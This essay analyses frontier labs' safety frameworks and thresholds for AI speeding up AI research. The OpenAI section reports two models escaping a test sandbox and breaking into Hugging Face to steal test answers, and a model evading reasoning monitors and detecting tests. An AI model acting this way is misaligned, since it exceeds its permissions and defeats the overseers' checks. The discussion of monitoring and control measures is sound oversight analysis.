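Such a large multiple has an advantage when measurements are imprecise. If estimates of progress are uncertain by a factor of three, an apparent doubling could easily be an error, while a fivefold change would be hard to attribute to error. Anthropic's lower threshold gives earlier warning but requires more precise measurement, which may be one reason Anthropic has found it so hard to apply.

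The best defence, though, is that OpenAI plans to act before the lagging indicator could warn it. It intends to have made significant progress on safety research, operations and security by the time a model reaches High. A 2025 analysis, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, judged that this level was not set too high, because models below it "aren't scary in this category". OpenAI also says that a model it forecasts will reach Critical needs extra safeguards during development, so OpenAI need not wait for several months of acceleration before adding them.

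This defence works only if OpenAI does enough at High. At that level, the framework requires protection against theft but does not require the company to slow down or check whether its staff still understand the research. The forecasting provision has the same gap as the word "expect" in Anthropic's policy, since OpenAI does not say how far ahead it will look or how confident it must be.

### The ratings so far

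The first models that OpenAI assessed under the 2025 framework, o3 and o4-mini, were below High in every category. GPT-6.2 Astra, launched on 17 November 2026, was the first model OpenAI released that reached High for self-improvement, so GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra must have been below that level. GPT-6.2 Sol, released the same day, did not reach High. OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra the first such model it is "deploying externally", so an internal model may have reached High earlier.

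These ratings are hard to reconcile with what OpenAI has said about its own research. According to *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026), OpenAI reported in early September that AI agents did three days' work for every day worked by its human researchers. That sounds like at least one assistant per researcher, though a day of an agent's work may consist of routine tasks that a mid-career engineer would delegate, and some of the agents may have run on unreleased models. OpenAI's definition does not include a way to convert days of agent work into a number of assistants.

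GPT-6 Astra, released the same month, was the first OpenAI model for which other models had a significant role in supervising training, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). AI was thus contributing more directly to its successor than before. Another limitation of OpenAI's levels is that they do not measure this contribution. The levels depend on how much a model helps researchers or accelerates progress, so a company could hand over a sensitive part of training to AI without approaching either level.

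OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for tests of Critical biological capability and Critical cyber capability. For self-improvement, it has sections on tests for High and on additional assessments, but none on tests for Critical. This fits the complaint that nobody has defined a superhuman research scientist well enough to test for one. It also means OpenAI may have little evidence for judging how far its models have moved from High towards Critical.

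The tests may also be getting less reliable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, points to OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. He credits OpenAI with admitting the High rating instead of avoiding it. He considers its extra monitoring and alignment checks worthwhile but doubts they would be enough when it mattered most. The High rating's effect on those precautions is hard to tell, because OpenAI also rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical for cyber capability, which already required stricter safeguards.

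### How OpenAI handled a Critical finding

OpenAI has not yet rated any released model Critical for self-improvement, but its models may have reached that level for cyber capability, where the framework prescribes the same halt. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a locked-down test environment and broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Several AI safety experts thought the models had crossed the Critical threshold (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*). But the threshold refers to working attacks on unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws in this case were severe enough. OpenAI did not say whether it considered the models Critical.

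Nolan also describes an earlier dispute over the framework's wording. In February, watchdogs accused OpenAI of skipping safeguards against misalignment for GPT-5.3-Codex, which the company had rated High for cyber capability. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only if the model could also operate independently for long periods. The framework is voluntary, although the EU's AI Act requires frontier companies to adopt such a policy. In both cases, OpenAI interpreted its own framework.

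On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a different model, Astra, which it was still developing. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Work that met the requirements could continue, so development did not stop altogether. But OpenAI did act before it was certain that Astra had reached the Critical level, which is better than the wording of the threshold alone would suggest.

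OpenAI had already slowed its training after the break-in at Hugging Face. It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run of this kind. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, attributes the slowdown to the break-in, the evidence about Astra, and rapid progress in the company's research. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitored. Staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false.

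OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical for cyber capability and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. GPT-6 Astra reached its first customers two days later, less than four weeks after the initial warning. In November, OpenAI set out its safeguards for each stage from training to release. They include a mechanism to stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

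The episode shows that OpenAI will delay a valuable model because of its framework, and that it interprets "halt further development" as stopping only the work that lacks adequate safeguards. This is reasonable for cyber risk because, if isolation works, a model cannot attack anyone outside its test environment, so training can continue there.

The same approach would do much less to limit self-improvement, because a model can speed up AI research even inside a perfectly sealed data centre. To contain this risk, OpenAI would have to restrict what the model works on or how quickly staff use its results. In August, OpenAI gave priority to safety research when deciding which paused work to move into the more secure environments first. A halt for self-improvement would also need to distinguish work by its purpose, but OpenAI used that distinction only to set the order in which work resumed.

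OpenAI would also be stopping work central to its plans. *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September 2026, includes an automated AI researcher in the first of the company's three main goals, along with "finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop". If that researcher became superhuman, it would meet the leading indicator for Critical. At five times the 2024 pace, even a two-week pause would lose OpenAI as much progress as it made in ten weeks of 2024, so the rule would require OpenAI to stop when a pause would set it back the most.

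In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. It had not yet done so when it gave Astra that rating, and it worked out the safeguards while developing the model. For cyber capability, it could draw on established security methods such as sandboxes, network isolation and monitoring. There are far fewer established methods for supervising research that no longer needs people, so OpenAI would have more to work out during a halt for self-improvement. It would also have a strong incentive to keep the halt short.

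## Google DeepMind's research thresholds and AI-designed algorithms

Anthropic defines dangerous acceleration as twice the normal pace, and OpenAI defines it as five times the 2024 pace. Google DeepMind, the Google laboratory that makes the Gemini models, gives no number. Its counterpart to their policies is the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). At the end of July, Google DeepMind still listed version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, as the newest. The framework sets two "critical capability levels" for machine-learning research, at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company takes precautions.

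### The two levels for AI research

A model reaches the acceleration level when developers have used it to speed up their work and AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates" as a result. It reaches the automation level when it "can fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that works on improving AI capabilities, at "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs".

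The word "any" makes the automation level ambiguous. If it means every team, the model must be able to replace whichever team Google picks, which is close to Anthropic's condition that its models could substitute for its entire research staff. If it means at least one team, a model that replaced five people tuning chip code would qualify, and the warning would come much earlier.

The acceleration level's definition doesn't specify what "substantially" or "historical rates" mean, so Google could act on a 30% speed-up or wait for a tripling. By definition, a model also can't reach this level until people have used it and progress has sped up, so no test of a brand-new model could show that it had reached the level.

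Google DeepMind also treats its own rate of progress as evidence of whether a model speeds up AI research. With other dangers, it has to allow for outsiders who work harder than its testers to draw out a model's abilities. But it does not expect anyone to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so if a model isn't speeding up research at Google, it probably isn't doing so elsewhere.

### What each level requires

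Google DeepMind recommends security level 3 for a model at the acceleration level and level 4 for one at the automation level, on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND. Level 3 may include requiring more than one person's involvement to access the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Level 4 may add isolation of the weights and stronger protection for data centres. The company recommends only level 3 at the acceleration level because it expects acceleration to come from systems of models built into a company's workflows, so a thief who had only the weights would gain less. Google DeepMind may accept weaker security than it recommends if that matches what other developers apply to similar models.

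At either level, the company must also write a safety case before it releases the model and before any "high-risk" use inside Google. The second requirement grew out of a September 2025 change that extended safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployments (Google DeepMind, 2025). Version 3.1 gives automating machine-learning research as an example of high-risk use, so Google may not use a model at either level to automate research until an internal body accepts the argument that this is safe. Anthropic's current measures do not include this requirement.

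Google DeepMind does not require a safety case for "further development", which leaves a large gap in the safety case requirement. The company could keep training a model, or start on a successor, before finishing the safety case for using it. The requirement would also come too late at the acceleration level, because a model reaches that level only through use, and much of the use the safety case is meant to govern would already have happened.

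Alert thresholds partly make up for this. Google DeepMind sets them slightly below each critical level, to catch a model that might reach the level before the next assessment. A model that crosses one triggers a response plan, but the plan may be to adjust the alert threshold if the company judges the risk acceptable and the model still far from the critical level. The company ties its full assessment to a new model's first external release, which is late for a risk that begins with internal use.

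Outsiders have no guaranteed role in any of this. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the Centre for the Governance of AI, objects that the company does not specify when it would bring in external experts, what they would see, or who could block a deployment. Proper review also takes time. *Lessons from External Review of a Frontier...* describes six people spending about a day a week for three months on one Google DeepMind safety case, with little input from the company. Three months is also the time between Google's releases of Gemini 3 Pro and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

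### What the tracked levels add

Version 3.1 introduced "tracked capability levels" for significant but not severe harm. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other, "stealth and situational awareness", belongs to the same risk category as AI research. A model reaches this second level when it is so able to learn about its own circumstances and evade basic oversight that Google DeepMind "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". The company then periodically assesses the risk, including in high-risk internal use. If the risk would otherwise be unacceptable, it adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

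The commentary supports the earlier layer of precautions but describes this definition as vague. It considers this arguably the most important tracked level to get right. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) had already used almost the same wording for a critical level. The report called that level exploratory and did not connect it to any criteria for accepting the risk. Version 3.1 moved the level down a grade and attached a procedure to it.

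Google DeepMind's framework has no tracked level specifically for research ability. If a model made Google's research 20% faster, the only part of the framework it might trigger is an alert threshold, and Google DeepMind has mostly tied those thresholds to a benchmark.

### How the Gemini models scored

The benchmark is RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning tasks that each take a human engineer several hours. Google DeepMind used five, leaving out two that need internet access. It simulated a budget of 32 hours per task, split into sixteen two-hour attempts, and on most tasks counted the best attempt. A score of 1 means the AI's solution performs as well as one written by a human expert.

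Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.04 in November 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27 three months later, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). On one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the running time of a script that fine-tunes a language model from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 seconds for the human solution. Google DeepMind placed both models below the alert threshold for research, but the model card does not give the score at which the alert would apply.

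Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the acceleration level, meaning that it could not yet substantially accelerate AI progress, because the model was below the warning threshold for automation. The company reasoned that RE-Bench covers only a narrow part of a researcher's work, so a model that does poorly even there is unlikely to speed up the whole. This reasoning is sound while scores are low. Once a model beats the human solution on average, the test provides little evidence against acceleration, and its tasks are too narrow to establish that research has accelerated.

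The inference also fits badly with the company's expectation that acceleration will come from whole systems of models and workflows, because such a system might speed up every team at Google without being able to replace any of them.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses research risks more generally. It finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and says that some components "are getting automated, but humans remain involved". Both can be true because a component can improve a great deal while the whole process barely speeds up. Google's own system for designing algorithms is a good example.

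### How AlphaEvolve works

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. It improves computer programs by trial and selection, and Google has used it on the software and hardware that train Gemini. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *AlphaEvolve*:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, which is code that runs any version of the program and scores it.
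2. The system picks an earlier version from its database and puts it in a prompt, along with other good versions and their scores.
3. Gemini models propose changes to the code. A fast, cheap model supplies many ideas, and a stronger one supplies fewer but better ones.
4. The evaluator runs and scores the new version. Quick tests can eliminate poor candidates before the expensive tests begin.
5. The database keeps high-scoring versions, plus some that take a different approach so that the search doesn't get stuck. The cycle then repeats from step 2.

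The method can succeed even if most proposals are useless, because the evaluator discards them, and nobody has to understand in advance why a change might help. However, it works only on problems where a program can score the answers.

One such problem was speeding up a kernel that multiplies large matrices during Gemini's training. The kernel splits each matrix into tiles, and its speed depends on how well the tile sizes suit the chip. AlphaEvolve found a rule for choosing tile sizes that made the kernel 23% faster on average and reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%. This took days instead of the months engineers would previously have needed. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, and simplified an arithmetic circuit for a future Google AI chip.

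Amdahl's law explains why making a kernel 23% faster cut total training time by only 1%. A 23% speedup reduces the kernel's running time by about 19%, so the kernel must have accounted for only about 5% of training time. Even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that 5%.

AlphaEvolve ran on Gemini 2.0 models, so Gemini was helping to make its successors cheaper to train. Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and noted that each round of this feedback loop took months. But the models were far weaker than today's, which matters for any limit on ability, such as Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude Mythos 5.2's skill at optimising kernels. Even a model that usually fails can produce useful kernels if a search gives it enough attempts and has a good evaluator.

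### Searching for new designs

A faster kernel lowers the cost of training the same model, while other systems redesign the model itself. Liu, Nan and colleagues (2025) describe one they built, ASI-Arch, in *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*. One AI agent proposes an architecture and writes the code, a second trains the model and fixes errors, and a third analyses the results for the next round. The system ran 1,773 experiments over about 20,000 hours of GPU time. It produced 106 designs that outperformed human-designed ones in one family, linear attention, which processes long texts with less computation than the usual method.

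The title oversells the result by comparing it to AlphaGo, the program that beat a Go champion in 2016. The margins were small, and the search used models of about 20 million parameters, with later checks at a few hundred million. Frontier models are at least a thousand times larger, and designs that perform better at small sizes often lose their advantage at larger ones.

*ASI-Evolve* (2026), a follow-up from the same research group, extended the search beyond architecture. Its best architecture beat DeltaNet, a human-designed one, by just under one percentage point on average. A method it found for preparing training data raised average scores by almost four points. If that pattern holds, a rule covering only AI-designed architectures would miss the more valuable contribution.

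An experiment by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, provides better evidence on scaling. In March 2026, he left an AI agent to improve the training code of nanochat, his small open-source language model, for about two days. The agent tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Karpathy then applied those 20 or so to a model with twice as many layers, and they still worked. Together they cut the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The model is still tiny, but Karpathy had already tuned the code by hand, so the agent wasn't just correcting beginner's mistakes.

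Anthropic's experiment on weak supervisors showed that such transfer is not guaranteed. A company therefore has to test an AI-designed change near full scale to know how much it helps, and anyone trying to enforce a limit on such changes would have to do the same.

### How small gains add up

If each AI-designed improvement makes training 1% more efficient and the gains compound, 70 improvements make training about twice as efficient (1.01^70 ≈ 2.01).

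This doubles efficiency once, whereas the companies' thresholds concern the pace of progress. For comparison, in Anthropic's illustrative figures, algorithms become three times as efficient in an ordinary year and 27 times as efficient in a year when overall progress is twice as fast.

| Gain from each improvement | Number that doubles efficiency | Number in an ordinary year (3-fold gain) | Number in a year at double the overall pace (27-fold gain) |
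|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 139 | 220 | 661 |
| 1% | 70 | 110 | 331 |
| 5% | 14 | 23 | 68 |
| 23% | 3 | 5 | 16 |

If each improvement were 1%, a company would need about 220 a year beyond the usual 110, or roughly four extra a week. That seems possible for a company with thousands of agents, but the calculation is optimistic because improvements to the same kernel overlap, some fail at full scale, and the easy ones run out. Karpathy's 20 changes averaged about 0.6% each. Six more rounds as good as the first would double training speed, but later rounds would probably yield smaller gains.

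No single improvement here would cross any company's threshold, and the total might go unnoticed too. If the 220 extra improvements came equally from four successive models, each model's share would make training about 1.7 times as efficient. Together they would make it nine times as efficient, which is the difference between an ordinary year and one at double the pace. Google DeepMind assesses models one at a time and could reasonably decide that none of the four had substantially accelerated progress. Its acceleration level would work better if it applied to all the company's models together, as Anthropic's threshold does.

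### What a rule on design could restrict

A rule restricting ideas that an AI proposed would be hard to apply because ideas rarely have a single author. Liu and colleagues traced the components of ASI-Arch's best designs and attributed about half to human research papers, most of the rest to the system's analysis of its own experiments, and less than a tenth to original ideas. An engineer who reads an AI's suggestion and writes a similar change could honestly claim it as their own, and the change would have the same effect on the next model.

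It may be more practical to regulate who chooses the ideas. AlphaEvolve discards most candidates automatically, so people could review the few that survive before any of them enters a frontier model's training. Google favours AlphaEvolve's code partly because engineers can read and check it, as they can with a rule for choosing tile sizes. But a final review gives people little influence over the search. The person who writes the evaluator decides what counts as an improvement, and the system will optimise for the evaluator's score even where it conflicts with what that person wanted. A rule that only people may write evaluators would keep them in charge of the goal while AI does the searching. It wouldn't slow the work much, because one evaluator can score thousands of candidates.

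The third option, the size of the gain, is most closely related to speed. A limit on individual improvements would be useless, because a company could keep making small changes indefinitely or split a large change into small ones. A cumulative limit would be harder to avoid. The company would record the measured gain from every AI-designed change used in a successor and multiply the gains together. If the limit were 20%, 19 improvements of 1% each would exceed it. The company might then have to produce a safety case or stop adding AI-designed changes to that model.

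Much of the necessary data already exists, because a system like AlphaEvolve has to score every candidate. The scores would need to be converted into gains in overall training, since a 23% gain on one kernel contributed only 1% to training. To check the total, an auditor could ask the company to train a smaller model with and without the changes and compare the costs.

That comparison measures the value of the changes, which can exceed what AI added. Google's engineers might have found a similar rule for tile sizes within a few months, in which case AlphaEvolve delivered a 1% saving a few months early and freed the engineers for other work. The record would overstate AI's contribution by crediting it with the full saving, and would omit the engineers' freed time. It would also omit contributions that no evaluator scores, such as advice on which line of research to abandon, and one piece of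 such advice could be worth more than all 70 small improvements.

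## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

A record of AI-designed changes would miss AI's help with debugging, advice and extra experiments. The alternative is to measure how fast a company's models are improving overall, compare that with an earlier period, and estimate how much of the difference AI explains. METR did this inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that, on clearly specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably explained most of the increase.

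### What METR could see

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment from Anthropic but used free access to Anthropic's models for much of the data analysis.

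The internal data included models that Anthropic had not released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR could date a model from the day most employees got access to it, which may be long before any public launch. METR did not ask to try these models itself. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, with the same pace before and after. With the internal models included, a lasting change of pace fits better.

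In return for this access, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR controlled the methods and conclusions, and could tell readers when a redaction mattered. To avoid helping its competitors, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

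METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR disclosed two possible pressures on its judgement. One team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR's willingness to criticise redactions could also affect whether companies give it access again.

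### How METR reached its estimate

The part of the case that outsiders can follow rests on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Single benchmarks are poor measures of progress over several years, because early models score near zero and later ones near 100%. The index combines many benchmarks using item response theory, a method from exam design. It places models and benchmarks on one scale, so a model's score reflects how hard its tests were, and the model doesn't have to take every test. The technical note *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* reports that Anthropic's version covers around 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

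To look for acceleration, an analyst fits one straight line to the scores over time before a break and another after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. METR placed the break in October 2025 and got a ratio of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which means that Anthropic progressed nearly twice as fast after the break as before it.

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also tried other reasonable analyses, most of which fit the data about equally well, and the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Much of this spread comes from assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. Capability has no natural unit, so a ten-point gain at the top of the scale equals a ten-point gain at the bottom only if those assumptions are right. If the top of the scale is too stretched out, recent progress will look faster than it was.

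METR's overall judgement also draws on the redacted evidence. Most of the team estimated about twice the earlier pace, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. Anthropic's threshold of 2 is in the middle of this range, so METR could not firmly place the company on either side of it, even after eleven weeks with internal data. OpenAI's multiple of five is well above the range, although OpenAI counts from a different baseline.

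The estimate also covers only tasks with clear goals and gradable results. AP (2026) left out this qualification when it reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Models could improve twice as fast at passing tests without improving that fast at open-ended work, and METR considers the link between the two uncertain.

### How much of the acceleration AI explains

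METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for roughly 80% of the current increase. Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure. According to Brinsa, one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them.

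Research going twice as fast as before is different from research going twice as fast as it would without AI. Suppose that the pace has risen from 1 to 2, and that AI supplies 80% of the rise. Without AI the pace would be 1.2, so the speed-up factor is 2 divided by 1.2, or about 1.7. Anthropic's threshold uses both comparisons, and on these central figures the company would meet the first and narrowly miss the second. The true factor could be higher, because if easy discoveries were running out, the pace without AI might have fallen below 1. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's report and Anthropic's policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

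The break itself has a rival explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread opened in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models had a similar break in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Their rate of improvement roughly doubled, and nobody credited coding agents, which were too weak at the time. Anthropic's models showed no such break until late 2025. Each company has therefore had one doubling, and Anthropic's could be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, about a year later.

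METR's account partly allows for this, since it thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic had also said that the gains it could identify behind Mythos Preview came from human research. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, the company interviewed the people involved and found that they had made the advances without significant help from the models of the time. But METR's 80% figure is about October 2026. A new training method could have started the acceleration, and AI could now be sustaining it as easy gains from that method become scarcer. METR saw relevant evidence that readers cannot see, so the attribution depends on trusting METR more than any other part of the report does.

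### Why Epoch AI saw no speed-up

As of August 2026, Epoch AI, which maintains the public version of the index, had found no recent speed-up. In an earlier speed-up, the best score on the index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than in the two years before. Epoch AI connects that change with reasoning models and reinforcement learning, but cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

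The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Epoch AI tracks the best public model from any company. A company that is behind can double its pace without changing that record until it takes the lead. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic did roughly this, catching up with the frontier that OpenAI had set. When METR included models from all developers, its ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR offers two interpretations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do.

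A regulator that watched the industry's public frontier could miss an acceleration inside one company, particularly among unreleased models. If it watched each company separately instead, it could mistake a company catching up with its competitors for self-improvement.

A company reporting its own speed-up also has a reason to treat small differences near a threshold as important. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR thinks this understated the acceleration. According to Brinsa, the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.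 The public wording was accurate, but a measurement this rough can't distinguish 1.97 from the threshold of 2.

### Why a share of the work is not a speed-up

Most figures that companies publish measure AI's share of the work. Claude writes over 80% of the code added at Anthropic, and according to the company's August figures, AI was "leading" 26% of its research work. Converting either share into a speed-up requires knowing at least how much of the researchers' time that work used to take and how much faster it now goes.

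Amdahl's law gives the conversion. Let *p* be the share of working time, before AI, that went on the tasks AI now speeds up, and let *s* be how many times faster those tasks go. The work as a whole then runs faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose AI does 75% of the work ten times faster. A job that took 100 hours now takes 32.5 hours, with 25 for the part AI doesn't do and 7.5 for the rest, so research runs about 3.1 times faster. If AI did its 75% instantly, the other 25 hours would remain, so research could run at most four times faster.

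Anthropic's published figure of 26% is compatible with very different speed-ups. The formula gives a maximum speed-up of about 1.35 times, assuming that the figure measures working time before AI and that AI helps only with the tasks it leads. But AI presumably helps with other tasks too. If the AI-led work took no time and the other 74% went twice as fast, research would run 2.7 times as fast.

The code figure fits the formula less well because it measures output rather than time. If coding used to fill half of a researcher's week and AI now did 80% of that coding instantly, *p* would be 0.4 and the ceiling would be about 1.7.

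However, the formula assumes that researchers do the same mix of work as before, only faster. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, shows that this assumption cannot hold at Anthropic. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If each unit of research needed a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work, and coding had taken half the time, then even infinitely fast coding could only have doubled code output. Anthropic's researchers must have changed how they work, for instance by running experiments they would once have skipped. When researchers can do more of the work that AI has sped up, the benefit can exceed the limit set by Amdahl's law.

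Kwa uses a more flexible model in which research output is the product of code and other work, each raised to the power 0.5. Eight times the code then gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output per researcher. This result hardly changes if code and other work are easier or harder to substitute for each other than the model assumes, but it does depend on the quality of the code.

### Adding computing power

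Faster researchers still need chips to test their ideas. A common model treats progress as depending on labour and computing power, each with an exponent below one. For example, if the exponent on labour is 0.4 and computing power stays the same, ten times the labour gives 10^0.4, or about 2.5, times the pace.

The table applies both illustrations. Its last column shows the pace of progress implied by the speed-up in researchers' work when AI makes tasks ten times faster.

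| Share of work AI speeds up | Researchers' speed-up if those tasks go 3 times faster | If 10 times faster | If instant | Pace of progress, at 10 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 75% | 2.0 | 3.1 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 5.3 | 10 | 1.9 |
| 95% | 2.7 | 6.9 | 20 | 2.2 |

On these assumptions, AI could speed up 90% of the work tenfold without quite doubling the overall pace of research. A company can therefore automate nearly all of its research before it reaches a threshold based on pace, and the last few percentage points of automation then matter a great deal.

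Labour's exponent is a guess, and the result is sensitive to it. Kwa cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher, that puts it at about 0.55. Researchers would then need to be 3.5 times as productive to double the pace, compared with 5.7 times at an exponent of 0.4. With Greenblatt's estimate, Kwa's productivity figure of 2.8 for Anthropic would make the pace about 1.8 times as fast.

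Cotra works backwards from METR's finding. If AI has doubled overall progress while training compute grows as before, then improvements in method must be arriving two to three times faster. This requires four to nine times the labour with an exponent of 0.5, or about six to sixteen times with 0.4. Cotra adds that faster research also uses up the easy discoveries faster, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Her estimate for today, which she calls very uncertain, is perhaps tenfold. By this she means the equivalent of giving each researcher ten working days for every actual day, which is worth more than ten times the staff because large teams lose time coordinating.

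The main disagreement behind these exponents is how soon computing power becomes the constraint. Some economists expect extra labour to achieve very little without extra chips. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) argues that METR's result counts against the strongest version of that view, because AI labour has already brought a roughly twofold acceleration. The post still considers a later bottleneck plausible. It adds that anyone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration has to explain it some other way, most likely by concluding that research effort yields more progress than people thought. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details.

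Thresholds that count only AI's contribution also miss the speedup from growth in computing power. Kwa supposes that a company's computing power grows eightfold over two years while AI makes its researchers 3.5 times as productive. AI has then doubled the pace of research, but AI and the added computing power together have made it 5.1 times faster, using Greenblatt's exponents. The combined figure is the relevant one if the worry is that institutions can't keep up.

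### Code counts and staff surveys

A company can count code cheaply and continuously, and the count reflects what people do and not what they think. But lines of code are a poor unit of research. Kwa's eightfold increase could shrink in three ways:

- AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In an earlier METR trial, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa's rough central figure, 1.83, would cut the eightfold increase to 4.4 and bring researchers' speed-up down to about 2.
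- People may write code that hardly matters. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks, which nobody would have written by hand.
- Researchers may spend more time coding because it has become fun.

Kwa still thinks that coding agents more than double researchers' output at Anthropic, with 2.5 times as a reasonable central estimate, though others at METR disagree. Part of his reasoning is that code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, to 8 times within two quarters. Wordier code is unlikely to explain so large a rise. If a limit were based on lines of code, though, staff could easily lower the count by merging fewer, longer lines or deleting unneeded code.

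OpenAI's September figure measures a different kind of output, three days of agents' work for every day its researchers worked. If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, OpenAI would have four times the labour, and with an exponent of 0.4, progress would be about 1.7 times faster. Much of the agents' work is probably routine, or work that nobody would have paid a person to do, so the true effect could be much smaller.

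Researchers surveyed about how much AI helps them have given high estimates. Anthropic's staff reported a median of four times their normal output in March 2026. In informal Slack polls in October, where people voted with emoji, the average was about twelve times. Cotra finds it striking that this is close to her own estimate of the labour required. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

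Survey estimates of AI's effect on productivity call for caution. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks how the March survey worded its question and how long people spent answering it. "Four times more productive" could mean finishing a given task in a quarter of the time, producing four times as many lines of code, or doing work worth four times as much. Anthropic's February risk report had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In May, METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the sample size and the framing of the questions, and said the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it.

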